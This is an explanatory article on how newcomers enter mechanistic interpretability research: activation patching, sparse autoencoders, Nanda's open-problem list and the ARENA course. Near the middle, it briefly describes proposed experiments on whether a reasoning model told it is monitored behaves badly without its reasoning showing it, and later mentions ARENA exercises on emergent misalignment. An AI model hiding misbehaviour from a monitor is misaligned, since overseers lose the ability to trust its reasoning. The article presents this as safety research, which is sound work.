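# Problem lists, courses and fellowships as ways into interpretability research

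## What interpretability research is and why beginners could start it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that produce the network's behaviour. No one writes down the procedure that those numbers carry out. In a February 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Neel Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. Nanda had worked on the subject at the AI company Anthropic and was about to join Google DeepMind.

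Earlier interpretability research often tried to explain why a model had made one particular decision. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, uses "mechanistic" for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems. The review's test of understanding is whether knowing a network's mechanisms lets a researcher predict its behaviour or reach some other goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

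### Inside a transformer

Newcomers mostly study transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, ChatGPT and most other language models. A transformer takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Mary" is one token, while "nappies" (Nanda's example) is two.

For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of that token and its position. The text then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. The final stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and whatever each component added, so a researcher can pick out one component's share. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a common choice for beginners' exercises, has 12 layers and 768 numbers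 per position.

Every layer contains attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights, so information can only travel forward through the text. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function. Nanda roughly describes the heads as routing information and the MLPs as processing it.

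After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. So if the logit for "Mary" is d higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John".

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the model as a graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and calls the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour the circuit for that behaviour. The paper, from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley, identifies a circuit for one small grammatical task in GPT-2 small. This result has since become a standard teaching example.

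### A patching experiment, worked through

The task is indirect object identification. An English speaker who reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" will continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually prefers "Mary" to "John" as well. To find the components responsible, researchers use activation patching: they copy an internal value (an activation) from one run of the model into another run and see whether the output changes. For a single attention head the procedure is this:

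1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save all the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run, and let the rest of the model carry on from there.
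4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "Mary". Then repeat with the next head.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is useful because it filters out a good deal of irrelevant computation. For example, the model also has to work out that a person's name should come next, but anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged.

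In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for his free software library, Nanda runs this experiment on eight sentences of the same pattern. On the clean prompts the logit difference averages +3.55, which corresponds to about 35 times the probability for the right name. On the corrupted prompts the same measure comes to −3.55. He then rescales each patched result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

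Each term is an average logit difference. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards the wrong name. Suppose patching one head raises the logit difference from −3.55 to −1.42. Its score is (−1.42 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or 0.30, so restoring that head alone closes 30% of the gap. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, because heads depend on one another.

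GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a full sweep takes 144 patched runs. Nanda found that only a handful matter much. Three heads in layers 3 to 6 (he counts layers from zero) appear to detect that a name has occurred twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry that information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence. From layer 9 on, heads copy the name that wasn't repeated into the output, although two of these late heads push towards the wrong answer. The patching scores only show which heads matter. Nanda inferred what they do from further checks, such as which words each head attends to.

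Wang and colleagues had already done this analysis rigorously. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and it carries out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time. When they replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages, 87% of that average difference remained.

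That is a good score, but the same paper gives the best reasons to be cautious about it. When the team disabled all the heads that normally copy the name into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive in this role took over. The team then searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the original effect, so the circuit was missing something that the model uses. They also left the MLPs largely unexplained.

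A beginner can run a patching sweep long before being able to interpret one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch only traces the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts above call for a name, so the experiment cannot find the heads that determine that the next word should be a name. The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The same happens if the behaviour needs both heads and only one is restored.

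### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Newcomers' projects also often use linear probes, which test whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text (French or not French, say) and trains a simple classifier, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations contain the information. Probes detect correlations rather than causes, so the model may still not use that information, which Sharkey and colleagues count among the open problems.

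The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to a difficulty with neurons and heads as units of explanation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so do some attention heads. One explanation is that a model represents more features of its input than it has neurons, by storing them as overlapping directions in the same space. An SAE is a small second network that tries to separate them. It takes an activation x, computes a long list f of feature values, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from that list:

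f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. In the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the active features. The weight on the penalty controls a trade-off between using few features and preserving the model's performance. In one set of runs on a four-layer model, with 131,072 available features, raising that weight from 2 to 10 cut the number of features active at once from about 82 to about 9, and the share of the model's predictive performance that survived the rebuilding fell from 96% to 84%. Researchers hope each feature will mean something to a human reader, but the formula doesn't require it, so they have to check feature by feature.

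### Why a beginner could start

The lack of suitable software was the first obstacle to be removed. Nanda has written that when he left Anthropic to do independent research, he was "extremely frustrated" by the free tools, because plenty existed for using and training models but very few for looking inside them. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a Python library whose core features he based on Anthropic's internal tool, Garcon. It loads an open model, saves its activations and lets the user insert a function that alters any of them during a run, so the patching step above takes a few lines of code. An earlier version came with more than 40 models, and the 2026 version can load over 9,000. Beginners can also start from other people's code. EleutherAI's *trlx exploratory analysis*, for example, adapts Nanda's notebook to a copy of GPT-2 that its author had trained to write only negative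 film reviews.

The experiments need little computing power because most of them use an already trained model and train nothing. The sweep over 144 heads requires 144 passes over eight short sentences, which should take minutes at most on one graphics card. StefanHex, a participant in the winter 2022 cohort of the MATS fellowship, published a tutorial and promised it would bring readers up to speed on practical transformer research in "just one weekend", with a free Google Colab account and no hardware of their own. The promise was about learning the method, not producing a finding, and StefanHex did not say how many readers had managed it. The free computing was also limited, and one reader later posted a reworked notebook because the original kept running out of memory.

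Nanda and Smith think that people "wildly overestimate" the skills required for interpretability research. They list linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, some PyTorch (the standard machine-learning library) and a thorough grasp of the transformer, which they suggest testing by writing and training a small GPT-2 from scratch. These requirements are modest by the standards of machine-learning research, but still demanding for someone without a technical degree or years of programming.

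The evidence on whether small models are worth studying is mixed. Nanda's best example in their favor on AXRP was the induction head, a type of attention head that continues repeated text. Researchers at Anthropic first found it in models with two layers, then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The indirect object circuit carried over less cleanly. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that mattered did not attend to the names. Anthropic has noted that training sparse autoencoders on larger models takes a great deal of computing, so a beginner with a free account is better placed to patch a small model than to train a sparse autoencoder on a big one.

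The last condition was a shortage of researchers, which Nanda calls the "standard answer to 'why has no one done this yet'" in the TransformerLens documentation. In April 2024 Anthropic put the number of full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability at perhaps 50, including 17 on its own team. The estimate appeared in a recruitment notice without a method and is now out of date, but no comparable later count seems to exist. The field has since spread. A year later, Sharkey's co-authors came from more than fifteen universities, companies and research groups, though they still judged that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before meeting most of its goals.

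Much of the case that interpretability is easy to enter comes from people who were trying to recruit newcomers, especially Nanda. The claims about tools and cost are easy to check and hold up well. The claim that beginners could make progress on important problems is harder to test, because it depends on what beginners went on to produce. Some of the old material is still in use. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, partly because a one-word answer is easy to score and partly because there is so much earlier work to compare with.

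### Four kinds of entry route

Since late 2022 newcomers have had four kinds of structured entry route into this work. A problem list offers questions that anyone may take up, with no supervision. A course teaches the methods through exercises with known answers. A hackathon gives small teams a weekend to carry out and write up one project. A fellowship places a newcomer with a senior researcher for a longer period, usually with a paper in view. The main dates for the tools and texts behind them are these:

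- 2022: Nanda releases TransformerLens, at first under the name EasyTransformer.
- November 2022: Wang and colleagues publish the indirect object circuit.
- January 2023: StefanHex's weekend tutorial, a product of the MATS fellowship, is online.
- February 2023: on AXRP, Nanda describes his new getting-started guide and his list of 200 open problems.
- April 2024: Anthropic makes its estimate of 50 positions, and Heimersheim and Nanda send readers who need an introduction to ARENA, a course with coding exercises.
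- 2025: Sharkey and colleagues publish their review of the field's open problems.

### Four levels of result

Programmes often report that participants "produced research", which can mean anything from a private write-up to a main-conference paper. A private write-up is a report that only a mentor, teaching team or selection panel reads. A public post is anything authors put online without a referee's approval, including code notebooks and preprints. A workshop paper has passed a usually light review for a one- or two-day meeting attached to a larger conference. A main-conference paper has passed full review at a venue such as ICML or ICLR, which rejects most submissions.

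The gallery of work in the TransformerLens documentation has examples at every public level, from posts to conference papers. The posts include Connor Kissane's notebook, which partially replicates the induction-heads research, and Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's Alignment Forum account of a circuit that completes Python documentation. Alex Foote and colleagues presented N2G, a method for describing what individual neurons respond to, at an ICLR workshop in 2023. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda published *A Toy Model of Universality* at ICML the same year.

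The levels measure how much outside checking a piece of work has passed, not how important it is. A careful forum post can be worth more than a weak workshop paper. The levels also take different amounts of time to reach. Conference review alone takes months, so a programme that counts its results on the final day will include write-ups and posts but miss any papers that grow out of them.

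## The list of 200 open problems and its successors

Newcomers who can run a patching experiment still need a question to investigate. In December 2022 Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a sequence of blog posts aimed mainly at beginners. He thought the field was young enough to have many easy questions left, and that beginners could make progress on some of them. He tried to support this claim by listing specific problems.

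Nanda warned that good research is hard to learn without a mentor and that he had little time to be one. He directed readers to two Discord servers and suggested writing to junior researchers such as PhD students. He also told them that a failed first project still counted as a success if it taught them something.

### Nine categories and four grades

Each category has its own post with the same four parts. Nanda first explains why he thinks the area matters, then gives advice on method and common mistakes, lists papers and tools (often including a notebook of working code), and finally sets out the problems. Each problem has a number, a grade, a question of a sentence or two, and sometimes a hint about how to set up the experiment. Nanda starred the problems that excited him most.

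The grades tell a reader what to expect:

- A: a good problem for a beginner, taking a few days to two weeks after some preparation.
- B: within a beginner's reach, but a substantial project of at least several weeks. Partial progress should come much sooner.
- C: harder or vaguer. Nanda advised against starting here, and thought some of these could fill an internship of two or three months.
- D: ambitious and only roughly sketched, so the reader has to work out what the project is before doing it.

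Nanda called the grades, especially the time estimates, rough and subjective. Despite its title, the list has 339 numbered entries, many of them small variants of nearby entries. The fourth category's name includes "polysemanticity" and "superposition", the technical terms for the mixed neurons and overlapping features that sparse autoencoders try to separate.

| Category | A question of the kind it contains | Entries | Graded A |
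|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | What does a single neuron in a one-layer model do? | 23 | 3 |
| Circuits in the wild | How does a language model continue "1 2 3 4" with "5"? | 38 | 5 |
| Algorithmic problems | How does a small transformer sort a list? | 33 | 9 |
| Polysemanticity and superposition | Does a model reserve dimensions for a token's position? | 45 | 6 |
| Training dynamics | Do the indirect object heads appear suddenly in training? | 38 | 6 |
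| Techniques, tooling and automation | When does activation patching mislead? | 59 | 10 |
| Image models | Does activation patching work on an image classifier? | 18 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | What has a small model learned in order to cross a grid? | 22 | 0 |
| Learned features in language models | Which neurons tell the animal "bat" from the sports one? | 63 | 25 |

Half the entries (169) have grade B, 91 have grade C and 15 have grade D. The A problems cluster in the last category, where much of the work is looking up a neuron on Nanda's website Neuroscope, reading the texts that activate it most, and testing a guess about what it detects. The list has no A problems for someone who wants to start with image models or reinforcement learning.

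### The template: addition modulo 113

The algorithmic category has the clearest example to follow. Nanda had already reverse-engineered a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

He gave a one-layer transformer about a third of all the possible sums. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest. After much longer training on the same sums it began, fairly abruptly, to get the unseen ones right, a pattern that researchers call grokking. Nanda examined the weights to find out what had changed, and found that the network had turned addition into rotation:

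1. For a few whole numbers k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the first input, a, by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together give a point on a circle. It does the same for the second input, b.
2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the point for the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which it adds up over the different values of k:
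   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the full score for every k. The wrapping needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns the point through k full circles.

Several values of k are needed to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 100 + 50, with k = 1, the right answer 37 scores 1, but 38 scores 0.998. With k = 40 (chosen here only for illustration), 37 still scores 1 while 38 scores −0.61. Each k gives high scores to a different set of wrong answers, so adding the scores for enough values of k leaves the right answer with clearly the highest total.

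*Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition* cautions readers of this result that the network receives a as a list of 113 numbers, all zero except for a one in position a, rather than as a quantity. The first step therefore amounts to looking up stored values in a table, and before training the network has no information that 38 comes after 37.

Nanda had good evidence that this was the procedure. When he deleted everything in the network that was irrelevant under his account, performance could even improve. The account also explained grokking. The network gradually built the trigonometric circuit while its results on unseen sums looked flat, then those results jumped once it dropped the memorised answers.

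Problems like this suit beginners because the models are tiny and the right answer to every input is known, which makes a wrong explanation easier to spot. Nanda was less excited about this category than about some of the others, though, and he guessed that the trigonometry would not carry over to other tasks. Even the worked example takes some effort. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes reproducing it with a partner after a group at the Recurse Center, a programmers' retreat, had gone through most of the ARENA course. They found it harder than the rest of the material.

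One of the listed variations is "5 digit addition/subtraction", graded B and starred. A newcomer would first have to train a model. Nanda advised adapting existing training code, removing optional components and checking that the next smaller model can't do the task. The newcomer would then measure the error separately for each digit of the answer. Nanda had seen each digit improve in its own sudden step. The newcomer would also need a hypothesis about how the model handles carrying. Two sums that differ only in whether the units carry would be a natural pair of prompts for activation patching. Nanda also suggested having the model write the answer backwards, starting with the units, which might be easier because the tens digit depends on whether the units carry.

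Quirke studied this network in *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition*. This early write-up proposes a hypothesis about the network's internal structure and a set of tests, and reports that the order in which the digits improve varies between training runs.

Another B problem starts with a circuit known from a larger model and looks for it in a smaller one, the reverse of the usual order. The newcomer trains a tiny transformer, with attention heads and no MLPs, on a bare version of the indirect object task. The model is given three names, two of them the same, and has to return the one that appears only once. The newcomer then works out the tiny model's method and compares it with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Toy models are useful only if they resemble real ones, and a beginner could use this comparison to check whether this one does.

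### One claimed solution, checked

Problem 3.3, graded A, is to "interpret a 2L MLP (one hidden layer) trained to do modular addition". This is Nanda's task with the attention heads removed. The blog post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* names this problem as its subject and claims to have solved it.

Its author trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 80% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it reached almost perfect accuracy on the remaining 20% as well. Plots of the neurons' activity showed regular waves. The weights from each input to a neuron turned out to follow cosine curves, with the same frequency for a and b but different shifts, s₁ and s₂. Leaving out a scale factor, each neuron computes

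ReLU(cos(wa + s₁) + cos(wb + s₂))

The neuron is most active when both cosines peak, which happens when wa = −s₁ and wb = −s₂, give or take whole turns. Adding these equations gives w(a+b) = −(s₁ + s₂). So if the neuron's output weights follow cos(wc + s₁ + s₂), it will most strongly raise the scores of answers close to a + b. In the post's example, a neuron might respond when a leaves a remainder of about 1 on division by 5 and b a remainder of about 2, and then raise the score of every answer with a remainder of about 3.

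A single neuron is a poor adder, though. A standard identity turns the sum of the two cosines into

2 cos(½(w(a+b) + s₁ + s₂)) cos(½(w(a−b) + s₁ − s₂))

The second factor depends on the difference between a and b, which is irrelevant to the answer. The network presumably needs many neurons with different shifts so that the unwanted part averages out.

The author tested three predictions. The first was that the output weights would follow a cosine with the same frequency as the input weights and a shift of about s₁ + s₂, and they did. The second was that exact cosines could replace the trained weights without much loss, and accuracy stayed above 80% with more than 90% of the neurons replaced. For the third, the author built networks without training, using neurons with random frequencies and shifts that followed the formula. These networks were right more than 95% of the time with 256 neurons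 and always right with 512.

This answers the problem as Nanda posed it. The first test is strong evidence, because nothing forced the output weights to match the input weights. The second is weaker. The original network was almost perfect, so a fall towards 80% means that the cosines leave out something the trained weights contain. The third shows that the formula can do modular addition, but the formula needed more than twice as many neurons as the trained network had, so the test can't show that the trained network uses only the formula. The post describes only one set of training choices. Its author suspected that others would give the same result but did not test this.

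The post contrasts the MLP, which used a broad range of frequencies, with Nanda's transformer, which used only a few. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that, despite such differences between neurons, MLPs and transformers both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The post had already suggested something similar by describing neurons as detectors of approximate remainders. Nanda thought an A problem like this one would take two weeks at most, but researchers were still working on the subject in 2025, when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

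### How many problems people took up

Jay Bailey, a reader who wanted to sort the problems by difficulty, collected them in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. It has columns for existing work and for the names of people currently working on each problem. Kunvar then made a Coda version, an online document with filters. It has the same title as the 2025 review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but is otherwise unrelated to it.

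The first 98 problems in Bailey's spreadsheet cover the first three categories and the start of the fourth. Eighteen of them have a link to finished or partial work. Easier problems are much more likely to have one: seven of the 13 graded A do, compared with eight of the 46 graded B and three of the other 39, which have a harder grade or a range of grades.

The share of problems with linked work varies as much between categories as between grades. Ten of the 33 algorithmic problems have linked work, compared with six of the 38 on circuits in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. Nanda had described the algorithmic category, the most popular of the three, as less exciting. One likely reason for its popularity is that a project on sorting or addition has a clear end, whereas someone can study a neuron in a language model indefinitely without having anything to report.

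The label "Existing work" is applied loosely. One link leads to a student's course project, described as a possible partial solution, another to a preliminary hackathon project, and a third to a paper that "may tackle the problem". Finished work can also be missing. The entry for Problem 3.3 doesn't link to the post on MLPs and still lists Bart Bussmann as working on the problem, with a date in May 2023. Someone has also pasted notes about a different problem over the question.

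*Card View for COP*, a page of the Coda document, extends the count to 260 problems, including all of the first seven categories. It lists existing work for only 13 of them. But the Coda document is less complete than the spreadsheet, marking existing work for nine of the 98 problems above where the spreadsheet marks 18. It marks only four of the other 162, three of which are automatic detectors for particular types of attention head. More problems have probably been worked on than these records show, but the records contain no evidence that beginners worked through most of the list.

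Signing up was also rare. In the whole Coda version, 12 of the 339 problems have a note from someone working on them. Ten of the notes date from 2023, and five of those ten are Kunvar's own.

Neither tracker shows who was a newcomer. A few notes suggest that someone was, such as one from a person who wanted a topic for a bachelor's thesis and another from a person doing a project for an introductory course on AI safety, but most give only a name, a date and an address. The trackers also can't show whether the list caused the work. The post on MLPs cites the list as the source of its question, but some links lead to research papers whose authors may have chosen their subject without seeing the list. The trackers also miss anyone who used the list and told nobody.

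### Later lists and their readers

*A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas* (Sharkey, 2024), published on 18 July 2024, contains unused plans from the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team had finished several projects and thought of more new ones than it could carry out. Apollo Research called Nanda's list "very useful for people breaking into the field", but warned that many of its ideas no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier.

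The Apollo list is written for more experienced readers. It has no grades or time estimates and gives little background. It opens with sparse autoencoders, which Nanda's list left out, and transcoders, a related kind of network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input using a few active features. One proposed project is to build public benchmarks for comparing these tools. Another is to write Python code for every rule researchers can find in a tiny language model, then measure how much of the model's performance the code reproduces. A capable beginner could attempt a small version of the second project, but would have to decide how to limit its scope.

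The list does make it easier for readers to find help, since each idea carries the first name of the person who proposed it and the team invited readers to get in touch. The team also admitted that some ideas were vague and that not every member considered each one a priority.

The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, whose co-authors include Nanda and several contributors to the Apollo list, sets out which problems the field might benefit from putting first. It groups them into improving the methods, applying those methods to particular goals, and dealing with the social and technical questions around the work. A problem of this kind can occupy a research group for years. For example, a newcomer can learn from the review why linear probes, a standard method, are weak, but still has to choose the model, dataset and first experiment. The review is more useful to someone who already has a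 mentor, or who wants to know why a small project might matter.

Nanda's later suggestions had a narrower purpose. He attached them to his documents for applicants to the MATS fellowship, who have to complete a short research project by a deadline. In 2025 he proposed experiments on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. An applicant could edit a key step in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or tell the model that someone is monitoring its reasoning and see whether it behaves badly without its reasoning revealing this. Nanda named a suitable open model and a set of maths problems, and the suggestions are similar in practical detail to the 2022 list.

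### How a list goes stale

On 19 July 2024, the day after the Apollo list came out, Nanda put a notice at the top of his own list. He wrote that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on, and that it was missing topics such as sparse autoencoders. He hoped to write a second version one day.

The list has dated more because the tools changed than because its questions were answered, since most entries have no recorded answer. In 2023 Nanda was already telling an audience that OpenAI had released something better than Neuroscope, the website that many of the A problems rely on. Sparse autoencoders then gave researchers an alternative to studying single neurons, so the category with the most A problems was also among the most likely to become outdated. Other entries depended on particular models, including three about a model that the group CarperAI had not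 yet released when Nanda wrote them.

A problem on the list can be good practice even if it is out of date as research. Modular addition is now a better exercise because learners can compare their work with several existing explanations, but it offers less chance of discovering something new. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and starred them by excitement, so readers can't use either rating to judge whether a problem is now better suited to practice or to research.

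Nanda placed the warning on his introductory post, but the instructions at the top of Bailey's spreadsheet still present the problems as current. At least five people signed up for problems there after the warning appeared, the last in May 2025. They may have missed the warning, or they may have read it and wanted the practice anyway.

Some of the upkeep is clerical. Each update required a contributor to leave a comment and Bailey to approve it. Someone would also have to remove old sign-ups, repair links and keep the two trackers consistent. At 15 minutes per entry, one pass through all 339 would take about 85 hours. The harder work needs an expert, who must read each claimed solution closely enough to tell whether it fully answers the question, then decide whether the question is still worth asking.

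A list tied to an application round avoids most of this work because the next round brings a new list. But nobody then has a reason to record which of the old questions were answered, so a newcomer who takes one up a year later may repeat work that an unsuccessful applicant already did.

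## The ARENA course and the self-study guides

Newcomers working from Nanda's list of questions had to learn the methods by themselves. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the methods first. It is a five-week course in London where participants work through coding exercises with known answers, and anyone can study the same exercises online. Only one of the five weeks is on interpretability, because the course covers technical AI safety in general.

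ARENA grew out of two earlier attempts to teach these skills. One was MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, which Redwood Research ran for people who wanted to work on AI safety. The other was a self-study curriculum in deep learning by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Callum McDougall founded ARENA, and he and David Quarel, its head teaching assistant, designed most of the curriculum. The second course, according to ARENA, lasted six weeks, from 22 May to 30 June 2023. Later courses settled into a five-week pattern, which ARENA 8.0 followed from 25 May to 26 June 2026:

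- Week 0 (optional): neural networks and PyTorch.
- Week 1: transformers and interpretability.
- Week 2: reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
- Week 3: evaluations, which test what a language model can do and how it behaves.
- Week 4: a capstone project of the participant's own.

Most ARENA participants have technical experience, even if they are new to interpretability. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. It looks for good Python programmers who already know something about AI safety, and applicants take a coding test and an interview.

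### The interpretability week

The week starts with the transformer itself. Participants write the components in PyTorch, assemble them into a working model, and practise training it and sampling text from it. Attention is probably the hardest component to get right. At each position a head computes three short lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then scores every position j, up to and including the current position i, by

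score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the lists (64 in GPT-2 small). The head turns these scores into weights just as the model turns logits into probabilities, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the sum of the values in those proportions, after one more matrix multiplication.

A common mistake is to forget the mask that hides later positions. The model then seems to learn extremely well during training, because it can copy the next token from the text ahead, but it fails as soon as it has to write text itself. ARENA supplies unit tests, short programs that check the learner's code, so participants can find errors in one component before building the next. One ARENA 8.0 participant said the day spent building GPT-2 "felt like I learned months of work in just a few hours".

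Participants then use TransformerLens to look for induction heads, which continue repeated text. These work in pairs with heads in earlier layers. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Smith" records that "Mary" came before it. At the second "Mary", the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of "Smith".

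A learner can find such heads without examining any weights. The standard test is to give the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The token at position 70 also appeared at position 20, so an induction head at position 70 should attend to position 21, which holds the token that followed it the first time. Each head's score, between 0 and 1, is its average attention to the corresponding position across the second half. The tokens have to be random because in ordinary text a model could guess many of them from grammar or meaning.

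Participants choose what to work on for the last three days. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a forum post by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes five or six large notebooks (documents that mix explanation with code for the learner to complete). Participants try one on Wednesday and another on Thursday, then spend Friday on whichever they prefer. The options include replicating the indirect object circuit, superposition and sparse autoencoders, linear probes, and inference-time intervention, in which the learner adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text. A participant in ARENA 5.0 mentioned reproducing many of the results on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes can recover the state of the board from its activations.

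For the 2026 summer course, ARENA added material on probes and on two more recent methods, activation oracles and attribution graphs. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations. An attribution graph traces how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. McDougall also wrote a separate chapter on "alignment science", with five sets of exercises that ARENA expects to take a day or two each. One set covers interpreting models that reason before they answer. Another covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

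The interpretability week has far more material than anyone can finish in five days. Some participants in ARENA 8.0 reported that they and others got through only about half of it, and several in ARENA 6.0 wanted a second week. The former teaching assistant thinks the notebooks are deliberately too long for a day, and that learners do well to skip exercises or look at a solution when they run short of time. Participants who complete the week have therefore built a transformer and found induction heads, but may not have opened the notebook on sparse autoencoders.

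### Pairs, teaching assistants and the capstone week

A typical day begins with a lecture at ten and ends at six, with about six hours of work in between. Participants do the exercises in pairs, working through the same code, and have to explain their reasoning to each other. They change partners during the course. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to match them with the people they work with best.

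A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through Slack. Participants in ARENA 8.0 praised the assistants more than any other part of the programme. The lectures had a mixed reception, and about ten of the 26 participants criticised them, usually for going too fast. Opinions differed most on pair programming. Many participants called it the most valuable format for this material, but ARENA acknowledges that others disagreed.

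In the capstone week, participants run a small project of their own and get careers advice. Researchers from safety organisations give talks on hiring, and former participants offer one-to-one conversations. ARENA 8.0 also included a hackathon, which gave participants a second chance to carry out a self-contained project.

The capstone is the only part of the course that resembles the output of the other entry routes, and it is poorly documented. After its second course, ARENA wrote that the capstones "generally far exceeded our expectations" and briefly described some of them. Its reports on courses 5.0 to 8.0 focus on skills, satisfaction and careers, and give no count of how many capstones became public posts or papers. Participants don't seem to regard the project as the main benefit. When ARENA asked what they had gained most from the programme, one person in the 5.0 cohort mentioned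 a capstone, as did three in 6.0 and two in 7.0. Capstones were not among the categories ARENA listed for 8.0.

### Four cohorts in numbers

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last. They rate their competence in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) and their confidence in specific tasks. They also guess how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

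| | ARENA 5.0 | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Apr–May 2025 | Sep–Oct 2025 | Jan–Feb 2026 | May–Jun 2026 |
| Applications | about 350 | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed at the end | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| With or studying for a doctorate | 11 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
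| Identifying a circuit, before and after | 4.0 → 8.0 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Guessed weeks to learn it all alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Guessed weeks for interpretability alone | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The 6.0 report gives the starting average for interpretability as both 3.7 and 3.4, and the 8.0 report gives the final average as both 6.4 and 6.3, but these differences are too small to matter. The total time for learning everything alone is the sum of participants' separate guesses for the four taught weeks, including the optional one. Based on that total, participants thought the course had taught them a little over twice as fast as they could have taught themselves.

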